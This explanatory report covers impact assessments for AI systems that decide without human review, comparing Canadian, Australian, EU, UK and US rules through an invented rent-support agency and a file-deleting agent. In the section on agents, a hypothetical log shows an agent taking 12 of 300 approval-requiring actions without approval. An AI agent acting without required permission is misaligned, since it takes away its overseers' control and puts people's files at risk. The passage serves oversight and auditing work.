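# Impact assessment for AI systems that act without human input: scope, error consequences and override duties

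## What an impact assessment is and when an AI system acts without human input

An impact assessment of an AI system is a documented study of how the system may affect people and the world. The organisation that builds or uses the system carries it out before use begins and updates it afterwards. Canada's federal government has required one for its new automated decision systems since April 2020. Australia's federal agencies must have the practice in place by 15 December 2026. A comparable duty starts in the European Union in December 2027 for public bodies and some private firms.

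An impact assessment matters most when a system acts before anyone has looked at the case. A caseworker who is about to stop someone's benefit can notice that the file looks odd and make a phone call, but if software stops the benefit by itself, no one has that chance. The organisation therefore has to plan in advance how it will take care over individual cases, and it records that plan in the assessment.

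### What the document contains and who uses it

The most general description comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards. Their standard 42005 appeared in May 2025 as guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, as ISO (2025) explains, and following it is voluntary. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines the assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which such an organisation considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), divides the document into eight parts:

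- the scope of the assessment
- the system: what it does, its purpose, its intended and unintended uses
- the data and their quality
- the algorithms and models
- the deployment environment, including places and languages
- the interested parties, starting with those the system affects directly
- the actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts, including failures and misuse
- the measures to address harms and benefits

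None of these headings is specifically about decisions that no person examines. An assessor using the standard has to add them, for example under what the system does or how it fails.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, has a shorter list for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended article, gives six items. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the categories of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, its human oversight, and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. For a system that acts alone, the items on oversight and complaints matter most, because they require the deployer to explain how anyone would catch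 or contest a wrong decision.

The deployer usually writes the assessment because it knows whose cases the system will handle. The provider, the organisation that built the system or put it on the market, supplies the facts about how it works. The Government of Canada advises departments completing its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, to assemble a team that knows the service, its users, the data and the system design. Departments must also consult their lawyers, starting at the concept stage. Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, an assessing officer completes the form and an approving officer with suitable authority approves it, including the risk ratings.

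All of these people work for the organisation that wants the system, which is a weakness. Outside readers can partly offset it, but the rules differ on who those readers are. Canadian departments must publish the final results on a public website in both official languages. EU deployers must send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but Article 27 doesn't require them to publish. The Australian approving officer works inside the government.

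An impact assessment informs the decision about whether to put the system into use and with which safeguards. In Canada, the completed questionnaire produces an impact level from I to IV, which determines requirements such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. Australian officials can stop after a short threshold assessment if every inherent risk is rated low. Article 27 is looser because it requires the deployer to notify the authority of the results but not to wait for its approval before launch.

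An assessment done after the design is fixed can change little. Canadian departments therefore complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again before the system goes live to check that the answers still describe the system the team built. The ISO/IEC draft covers later changes in more detail. Under the draft, an organisation should consider reassessing when there is a new use, new data, a drop in performance or a change in the law. If the organisation is making the change itself, it should do so beforehand.

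### Decisions that take effect before anyone looks

An autonomous decision is an output or action that takes effect before any person has examined that case. The people who wrote the rules or trained the model worked from a policy or a data set and never saw the case. An auditor may review it later, but only after the decision has taken effect.

Software that stops benefit payments is a clear example of a system that acts without human input. A program compares the income a claimant declared with the income in a tax record. If the recorded income is above the limit, the program cancels the next payment and sends a letter. An official looks at the file only if the claimant complains, and by then the claimant may be late with the rent.

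Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive. An agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools or machines. This one lists the files, classifies one as a duplicate and deletes it. Nobody examined that file before the agent deleted it, although the deletion looks supervised because the employee gave the instruction. How much this matters depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and quickly someone can undo the effect. If the file was not a duplicate, the employee can restore it from a good backup in ten minutes, but without a backup the work is lost.

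A car may brake by itself while a driver is behind the wheel. When the sensors register something that resembles an obstacle, the software applies the brakes within a fraction of a second, so the driver has no time to examine the decision and can only react to it. If the road was clear, the braking may injure someone in the car behind. That person is an affected person, a term that covers anyone whose rights, money, health or opportunities a decision changes, whether or not they use the system.

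Legal categories do not exactly match this definition. Canada's directive is broader because it covers both partial and full automation of administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reserves "fully automated" for a system that "makes the decision on its own about a client". Under other laws, the test is whether a human was meaningfully involved, which means that someone who understood the output looked at the relevant facts and had authority to change the result. A person who clicks "approve" without reading may not meet that test.

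### An invented example: rent support

In this invented example, a public agency pays rent support to tenants and uses an AI system to help handle 200,000 renewal cases a year.

| What happens to the case | Cases a year | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Support renewed | 160,000 | The system alone |
| Support reduced or stopped | 30,000 | The system alone |
| Case passed to an official | 10,000 | An official |

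So 190,000 cases, or 95 per cent, end in an autonomous decision. That count includes renewals because they can be wrong too, even though the tenant keeps the money and nobody protests. The household may have qualified for more, or it may have stopped qualifying and face a demand for repayment a year later. The system also selects the 10,000 cases that an official sees, without human input.

At this volume, each percentage point of error among the automatic reductions and stops leaves 300 households a year with the wrong amount or nothing. The errors are also unlikely to be spread randomly across households. For example, tenants paid every four weeks sometimes receive two wages in the same calendar month. If the software treats the total as a normal month's pay, it will calculate their income as twice what it is and stop their support.

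Among fifty officials, some would make this mistake, but others would spot it and might correct it by talking to their colleagues. The software repeats it every time the same pattern appears, possibly thousands of times in one overnight run, until someone changes the code.

Without a caseworker, a pattern of errors may go unnoticed. The caseworker was the one person who saw many individual cases and knew what an ordinary one looked like. The tenant sees one letter and cannot tell whether it is a slip or part of a pattern. The agency's managers see totals, and may mistake a rise in reductions for the savings they had hoped for. Households that receive too much have little reason to report it.

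Officials do not necessarily make fewer mistakes than software. They get tired, they disagree with each other, and some approve whatever the screen shows. Software has the advantage of repeating a mistake exactly, so an agency that keeps good records can trace every household affected once it understands a single case, but someone has to find that case first. The Government of Canada acknowledges that developers cannot easily foresee all the risks of automated decisions, and suggests that departments may review their assessments more often where volumes are high or the system affects many clients. The rent-support agency would need frequent reviews by either measure.

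### The main instruments and their dates

Whether the agency would have to write an assessment depends on where it is. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Is an assessment compulsory? | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making, with its Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Yes, for most federal departments | Applies to new systems since 1 April 2020; latest amendments 24 June 2025 |
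| Australia: AI impact assessment tool, under the policy on responsible use of AI in government | Yes, for federal agencies' uses within the policy's scope | Policy in effect since 15 December 2025; agencies must implement the requirement by 15 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, for public bodies, private providers of public services and some lenders and insurers | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems; template still a draft |
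| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35 | Yes, where a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, the Article 35 duty remains | Act passed 19 June 2025; effect in stages |
| California: privacy regulations on risk assessment and automated decisions | Yes, for businesses that the state's privacy law covers | Since 1 January 2026; assessments of older, continuing uses due by 31 December 2027 |
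| Colorado: SB 26-189 | No | From 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge delays it |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | No, voluntary guidance | May 2025 |

Canada's directive is the oldest of the rules written specifically for automated decisions. The government launched it in March 2019 and has amended it several times, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The June 2025 amendments were meant to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring. They also added more detailed questions about systems and impacts to the questionnaire. The Government of Canada (2024) counted about 97 institutions under the directive but listed the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, among those outside it. The directive also doesn't cover a system from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies it.

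Australia came later and is still phasing its rules in. Its policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, with exceptions for the defence portfolio and the intelligence community (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check every new AI use against the policy's scope criteria during the design phase and document the result. A use within scope then needs an assessment before deployment.

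Article 27 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union (2026) adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems that decide on public benefits. The law firm Cooley (2026) attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready.

Cooley's summary table also gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use, without qualification. In the Regulation, that date covers only systems already on the market or in service before the new rules apply, so a public body that starts using a newly launched system in 2028 cannot rely on the later deadline. If the invented agency were in the EU and already running its system today, it could wait until August 2030 to comply with Article 27, provided nobody significantly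 changed the system's design after December 2027.

The official template for the assessment is not final either. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, has produced only a draft. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft came out on 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

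In the meantime the agency would still have to carry out an assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, the Union's data protection law. That article requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Its examples include systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, a description that closely fits a rent-support system. The 2026 Regulation would let the agency, as deployer, refer to this assessment or copy parts of it when writing the one required under Article 27.

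The United Kingdom kept the assessment duty in Article 35 of the GDPR when it left the European Union. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept that duty too, but rewrote the separate rules on decisions made solely by automated means. Those rules now depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

The two US states in the table have moved in opposite directions. California's privacy regulator requires a risk assessment from businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing and jobs. The state's privacy law doesn't cover public agencies, so a Californian counterpart of the rent-support agency would have no duties under these regulations.

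In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required impact assessments for high-risk AI systems, but repealed it before the requirement took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced in the Senate on 1 May 2026 and enacted on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It dropped the impact assessments, the risk assessment programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

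After an adverse decision, Coloradans can still correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the result, though the privacy group EPIC points out that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such technology. These rights help people who know that a decision went against them and suspect that it was wrong, but the statute no longer requires companies to look for such errors before they deploy a system.

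## Finding the decisions that no person makes

An assessor has to know which decisions a system makes alone before estimating how often it errs, but the organisation's own managers may not know. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers that recruit with automated tools. Many were probably making decisions about candidates with no meaningful human involvement, and several either did not realise this or did not acknowledge it, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

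The assessor therefore builds a decision inventory, which lists everything the system produces or does and notes who, if anyone, could have stopped it.

### Building the inventory

The assessor should start from the software rather than the procedure manual, because the manual only describes the review that is supposed to happen. The assessor should list the records the software writes to a database, the payments it starts or stops, the letters it sends, the scores it passes to other programs, and the order in which it sorts a queue. The list should also include cases where the software takes no action. If a fraud filter doesn't flag a payment, for example, the payment goes through without anyone examining it.

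For each item the assessor answers five questions:

1. Who sees it before it takes effect?
2. What information does that person have?
3. How long does the person spend on it?
4. What power does the person have to change it?
5. What happens if nobody responds?

If the answer to the first question is "nobody", the item is an autonomous decision. If somebody sees it, the other four answers show whether that person could really have changed the result.

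The last question, what the system does when nobody answers, is easy to forget. Suppose two systems present the same proposal to the same official on the same screen. One waits until the official answers, while the other goes ahead after 48 hours without an answer. In a week when half the office is ill, the second system makes many decisions alone, although the manual still describes it as supervised by officials.

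For the rent-support agency, the first version of the inventory might look like this.

| Output or action | Cases a year | Who sees it before it takes effect | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew support | 160,000 | Nobody | The payment goes out |
| Reduce or stop support | 30,000 | Nobody | The tenant receives less or nothing |
| Choose whether to pass the case to an official | 200,000 | Nobody | The system's choice stands |
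| Hand a case to an official, with a proposed result | 10,000 | An official | The assessor has to find out |

Most descriptions of such a system leave out the decision in the third row, because passing a case to an official looks like administration. But the system decides whether to refer every case, and when it wrongly keeps one, no official sees a household with complicated circumstances. The assessor should also check what happens to the rent money while a referred case waits. If the software withholds the payment, that is another autonomous decision, even though an official has the file.

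### What counts as one decision

The number of decisions that no person makes depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. Software rejects 480, and a manager reads the other 20, interviews five people and hires one.

If the assessor counts whole workflows, there was one decision, the hiring, and a manager made it. Counting each decision about a person shows that the software rejected 480 applicants on its own. Counting single actions, such as extracting a date from a CV or sending an email, would produce thousands of entries, most of them harmless.

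The decision about a person is usually the best unit to count, since that is what the person experiences and can contest. Single actions are a better unit where each can do damage by itself, as when an agent deletes files. The workflow is useful for describing how the parts fit together, but counting by workflow obscures the 480 rejections because the same workflow includes one careful manager.

*What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO's publication on automated decision-making, warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can more easily misjudge human involvement as well. One of the ICO's examples is a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor eventually treats each patient, so an assessor who takes the treatment to be the decision will find a human involved. But if nobody reviews the sorting, the system alone decides how long each patient waits, and the ICO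 classes that as automated decision-making.

An early score can also settle a later decision that a person formally signs. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores (case C-634/21, 7 December 2023). Under the judgment, as the trade journalist Rijo (2026) summarises it in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a score that one company produces can itself be an automated decision if a bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it. The judgment brought credit bureaus under the same rule as lenders, even though bureaus do not themselves refuse loans.

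An inventory should therefore include scores that the organisation buys from outside or sells to others. To see how much a score matters, a bank can compare it with its officers' decisions. If they refused 990 of the 1,000 applicants below a certain score, they may have simply followed the score, or they may have found good reasons to refuse in nearly every file. To find out, the bank can give a sample of the files to other officers with the score removed. If those officers would have lent to one applicant in seven instead of one in a hundred, most of the applicants they would have approved were refused because of the score.

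### The legal tests on the same cases

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under the European data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, a decision falls outside this rule only if human involvement is meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo notes, so the rule still applies if a clerk simply confirms every score. An organisation may make a decision covered by the rule only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

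In the largest case so far, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings, and deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without any person reviewing the decision. Drivers immediately lost their income from Uber, and those with persistently low ratings were removed permanently. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has ended the practice but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The GDPR does not forbid companies to rate or remove drivers. Asking the first of the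 inventory's five questions, who sees the item before it takes effect, would have shown that no person reviewed the deactivations.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new version, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to alter the result. The review has to happen every time, before the organisation applies the decision to the person and while the review can still affect the outcome. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

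That guidance is still a draft, as far as the ICO's publications show. The ICO released it on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final version was due in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The phrase "no meaningful human involvement" is in the law, but the detailed criteria in the guidance may change.

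The ICO counts either approving or refusing a benefit as a significant decision, and gives housing support as an example. In the UK, the rent-support agency would therefore have to include its 160,000 renewals. The parallel rule for law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act, is narrower and refers to an "adverse legal effect".

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Under § 7001(e)(1), technology falls outside that description only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, consider this a relatively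 high bar. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the regulator dropped those words, which eased worries that the rules would cover calculators and spreadsheets. The duties that depend on this test, such as giving notice and letting people opt out, start on 1 January 2027.

Canada's federal directive covers a system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's information, even when the officer studies the case and makes the final decision. The government leaves out systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18.

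The table compares the rules on a single kind of decision by showing whether each rule's test would cover a loan refusal. It leaves aside which lenders each law binds.

| How the refusal comes about | GDPR Article 22 | UK, with the ICO's draft | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses and nobody looks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer confirms the refusal without opening the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
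| An officer studies the file and the software's score, then decides | No | No | No | Yes |
| An officer nearly always follows a credit bureau's score | Yes, the score itself can be the decision | Depends on the officer's review | Depends on the officer's review | Yes |
| Software refuses a 17-year-old because a statute sets the age at 18 | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable | No |

The UK entry in the last row follows from the ICO's view that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that choice itself, and the till just applies it.

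California's privacy and employment regulations differ on whether they cover a system whose output a person reviews before deciding. If a hiring manager reads a software ranking and the applications before choosing a candidate, the privacy regulations don't treat that as automated decision-making. The employment regulations do cover the ranking, as Francis and Gluck point out, because they apply even when a human makes the final decision, provided the system influenced or supported it.

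Article 22 comes close to a ban on fully automated decisions, so organisations have a strong incentive to put a person at the end of the process. A company can employ someone who reviews decisions properly, or it can spend less on a token reviewer and hope that no regulator checks. The UK has weakened that incentive. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can now automate most decisions openly, although it still needs special grounds for using data such as health records. Organisations still have some incentive to use a token reviewer, because the safeguards cost money and don't apply when a person genuinely reviews the decision.

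A Canadian department can't take a system out of the directive's scope by having a person sign off on its decisions, but it might try to by describing a system that exercises judgement as one that only does arithmetic. A drawback of the broad scope is that a tool that summarises files for officers falls under the same directive as one that refuses benefits.

For an inventory, the Canadian approach is the better starting point because it requires the assessor to look at scores and summaries before deciding whether they matter. The privacy group EPIC has criticised the UK guidance for addressing an "extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making, and an inventory limited to that area would miss most early scores. But the assessor should add the simple calculations that Canada leaves out. For example, an arithmetic error in the rent-support system stops support for tenants who receive two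 wages in one month.

### Agents: from user roles to an action list

An agent's decisions are harder to count because one request can lead to hundreds of actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent waits for approval before acting on its own suggestions. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides up the tasks with the agent, works in parallel with it and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works over long stretches, and asks the user for preferences and advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take direct control. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

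An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. A developer can set up the same model with the same tools at any of the five levels, so an assessor can't infer how much an agent does alone from how capable it is. Autonomous actions can begin as low as level 2, where the agent carries out its own tasks while the user works on others.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent may therefore have an approver for every action and still have no human involvement, because the approver is also software.

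The five roles describe the relationship as a whole, but harm comes from particular actions. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent's tools limit that capacity, so an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little damage. The assessor therefore needs a list of what the agent can do, sorted by how much permission each action requires and how easily someone can undo it. The list for the earlier example, an agent that frees up space on a shared drive, could be as follows.

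| Action | Can someone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in the named folders | Nothing to undo | None |
| Move a file to a holding folder | Yes, in a minute | None, but the agent logs the move |
| Delete a file that has a tested backup | Yes, in about ten minutes | One approval for a list that the employee has read |
| Change who can open a folder | Partly: someone may already have copied the contents | Approval each time |
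| Delete a file that has no backup | No | Approval each time, after the employee has opened the file |
| Send a file outside the organisation | No | Blocked |

The first two rows are autonomous by design, which is reasonable because a mistake there has almost no consequences. The permissions in the other rows should be enforced by technical limits. If the agent's account can delete anything and the agent is only instructed to ask first, the files are safe only as long as the agent follows that instruction.

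Once the agent is running, the assessor can check the list against the agent's log. Suppose the agent takes 4,000 actions in a week, 300 of which required approval, and the log shows no prior approval for 12 of those 300. The agent acted without permission in 4 per cent of the cases where it needed it. The assessor should report this figure rather than 12 out of 4,000, because thousands of harmless actions, such as listing files, would lower the rate without making the agent any more likely to get approval when it needs it.

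Regulators have not settled how the legal tests apply to agents. The ICO's call for evidence, open from 8 October to 20 November 2026, sets out its current reading of the law on automated decisions and five other themes. The answers will feed into a statutory code of practice. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, expects it to indicate what standards the ICO will set for agents' permissions and logging, though the document is not binding.

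An employee who has to answer 300 approval requests a week may start to click "yes" without reading them. No action list prevents this, and the log will still show that a person approved each request.

### When the 10,000 referred cases count too

The rent-support agency has the same problem with its officials. Its 190,000 automatic results are plainly autonomous. The other 10,000 cases carry an official's name, but the name alone doesn't show that anyone examined them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The draft guidance sets no minimum review time and no share of results that reviewers should change, so the agency has to choose its own measures and justify them.

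The agency can start with the time officials spend on each case. Suppose it asks a few experienced officials to work through typical files, and none can open and compare the tenancy agreement, payslips and tax record in less than eight minutes. If the case-handling software then shows an average of 8.6 minutes for the 10,000 referred cases, that seems just about acceptable.

The average is misleading if officials spent 20 minutes on each of 4,000 cases and one minute on each of the other 6,000. That also gives 8.6 minutes:

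(4,000 × 20 + 6,000 × 1) ÷ 10,000 = 8.6

In 6,000 cases, then, the official can't have read the file in the time recorded. A few may have an innocent explanation, for instance that the official read the papers the day before and came back only to enter the result. The software's record of which documents the official opened, and when, will usually show whether that happened.

The second measure is the share of results that officials changed. Suppose they changed 400 of the 4,000 slow cases, or 10 per cent, but only 20 of the 6,000 quick ones, or 0.3 per cent. So few corrections would be surprising, because the system passed these cases to officials instead of deciding them. A low share does not prove that the review was careless, however, since a system that is nearly always right needs few corrections.

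To find out, the agency can pick 300 of the quick cases at random and have other officials decide them without seeing the system's proposal. Suppose they reach a different result in 27, or 9 per cent. At that rate, they would reach a different result in about 540 of all 6,000 cases, or between about 350 and 730 allowing for chance in the sample, compared with the 20 that the original officials changed.

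Not all of those 540 are mistakes, because two careful officials sometimes disagree. The agency can measure how often by giving some of the files to two officials separately. If they differ in 4 per cent of cases, ordinary disagreement accounts for about 240 of the 540. For the other 300 or so households, the result probably depended on whether anybody read the file.

Watching officials work can reveal other signs that their review is nominal. They may see the proposed result but not the payslips behind it. They may need to write a justification or get a supervisor's consent to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it. A daily target may leave them four minutes per case. If they change far fewer results on busy days than on quiet ones, workload is influencing the decisions. An official who reads everything may still defer too readily to the system's proposal, but that concerns the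 quality of the review, and here the agency is asking only whether a review took place.

The agency should reclassify case by case. The ICO's draft supports this, because its criteria apply each time a reviewer decides about a person. The 4,000 slow cases remain human decisions, provided the officials also had the authority and documents they needed. The 6,000 quick ones count as autonomous, which raises that total from 190,000 to 196,000, or 98 per cent of all renewals. If officials had no power to change the proposed result, all 10,000 would count as autonomous, however long the officials spent reading. So would any case in which the software applied its own proposal because nobody answered in time.

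The agency can either accept the higher figure and treat those cases like the other autonomous decisions, or have officials spend 20 minutes on each of the 6,000 cases. The second option would take another 1,900 hours a year, a little more than one full-time official works.

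## Deciding whether an assessment is required and how demanding it must be

The rent-support agency now knows that its system decides at least 190,000 cases a year without human input. Before working out which assessment it must carry out, the agency has to find out whether the law lets software make those decisions.

### Legal authority

In Australia, an agency generally needs "express legislative authority" to automate an administrative decision under an Act, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). Some Acts give the power to a particular person, such as a minister. A minister who relies on the software's output without properly validating it may not have done what the Act requires.

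Suppose the law on rent support provides that "the director" decides whether a household still qualifies, and doesn't mention computers. Even if the system got all 30,000 reductions and stops right, a tenant could argue in court that nobody with the power to stop the payment had decided to stop it. An impact assessment can't fix that legal problem, and the Digital Transformation Agency warns agencies not to treat its tool as authorising a use of AI. The agency responsible for rent support should therefore ask its lawyers before anyone fills in the form.

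On the same issue, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a yes-or-no question on whether the project will need new policy or legal authority. The question is in the project part of the questionnaire, where answers add risk points. The question would be a poor safeguard by itself, because a missing legal power is just as serious when the rest of the project scores low. The department should find the problem earlier, when it consults its lawyers at the concept stage.

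### What triggers an assessment

Whether Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires an impact assessment depends on who uses a high-risk system and for what. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, summarises the duty as covering public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or insurance risk. Fraud detection is outside the credit category, so a bank has no duty under Article 27 when its software freezes a customer's payment on suspicion of fraud, although the customer may be unable to pay the rent that day.

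Article 35 of the GDPR could still require the bank to write an assessment, because that duty applies whatever the organisation's business.

Section 7150 of California's privacy regulations lists the activities that require an assessment. They include making significant automated decisions, using personal information to train technology for such decisions, selling personal information, and processing sensitive personal information.

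Canada and Australia both use five criteria, but combine them differently. A Canadian system has to meet all five: a federal department uses it, the department developed or bought it after April 2020, it plays a part in an administrative decision, it replaces or assists human judgement, and it is in production. One "no" takes the system out of the directive. In Australia one "yes" is enough to bring a system in. The Digital Transformation Agency lists these criteria:

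- use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm
- the AI will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may interact with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- the AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information
- the Digital Transformation Agency has classed the use as an elevated risk

The table applies the rules to the rent-support system and to the agent that frees up space on a shared drive.

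| Rule | Rent-support system | Agent that deletes files |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes | No, unless its use is on the high-risk list |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes | Only if the files hold personal data and the risk is high |
| California, § 7150 | No, because the user is a public agency | Only for a business, and mainly if the files hold sensitive personal information |
| Canada | Yes | No, because it makes no administrative decision |
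| Australia | Yes | Yes, if losing a file could do more than insignificant harm |

The Canadian directive probably requires an assessment for the rent support software, even though the agency might argue that the software only applies income limits from a statute, a use the directive excludes. The software also selects which 10,000 cases go to an official, and the Government of Canada counts sorting applications by machine-defined complexity as within scope.

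Most of these rules require an assessment when a system makes a decision about a person or uses personal data, so an agent that can destroy an organisation's only copy of its engineering drawings may need no assessment under any of them except Australia's. An organisation that uses such agents has to set its own trigger. It can use the action list from the inventory to identify every agent that can take an action nobody can undo, and assess those agents.

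For borderline cases, the *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* include a screening step, a shorter examination that settles whether a system needs the full assessment. The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law, wrote the rules for public administration. Screening takes a few days and catches systems that the writers of a list didn't foresee. It is only useful if the authority records why it decided against a full assessment, since otherwise nobody can check that decision.

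### How Canada scores a system

Once the duty applies, Canada uses a points system to decide how strict the safeguards must be. These are the maximum scores the Government of Canada published in October 2025.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
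| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 65 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **75** |

The department adds up its risk points to get a raw score and adds up its mitigation points separately. If it has at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points (80 per cent), it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing. It then divides the score by 169. A result of up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 per cent is Level II, 51 to 75 per cent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

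Suppose the rent-support agency is a Canadian department and its answers add up to 88 risk points:

88 ÷ 169 = 52 per cent, which is Level III

With 59 mitigation points the agency gets no deduction and stays there. With 60, it gets the full deduction:

88 × 0.85 = 74.8, and 74.8 ÷ 169 = 44 per cent, which is Level II

The threshold changes whenever the government revises the questions. For example, if the maximum rose from 75 to 77, the agency would need 62 points.

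The deduction lowers a system by one level if its raw score is roughly 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149, and otherwise leaves the level unchanged. For example, a system with 110 risk points falls to 93.5, or 55 per cent of the maximum, and remains at Level III however good its safeguards are.

### What the sixtieth point changes

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the June 2025 amendments, attaches these requirements to the levels.

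| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person | A person |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval before launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The government's later guidance cites different paragraph numbers, so the draft must have changed before it was adopted, and a department should check the table against the directive in force. The Level III rules on the final decision and on approval were already in a version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that predates the draft. That version required no approval for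 Level I and II systems.

The sixtieth point does not affect peer review, which is the same at Levels II and III. It moves approval down one rank, from the deputy head to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who has more reason to want the system running.

The change in who makes the final decision is far larger. At Level II the agency can launch the system as designed, with people involved in quality assurance and able to override it. At Level III an official has to make every final decision, including the 190,000 the system was going to make alone. If officials spent 20 minutes on each of these, as they did on the cases they examined properly, the work would take about 63,000 hours a year, or about 35 full-time officials. The agency would probably drop the project.

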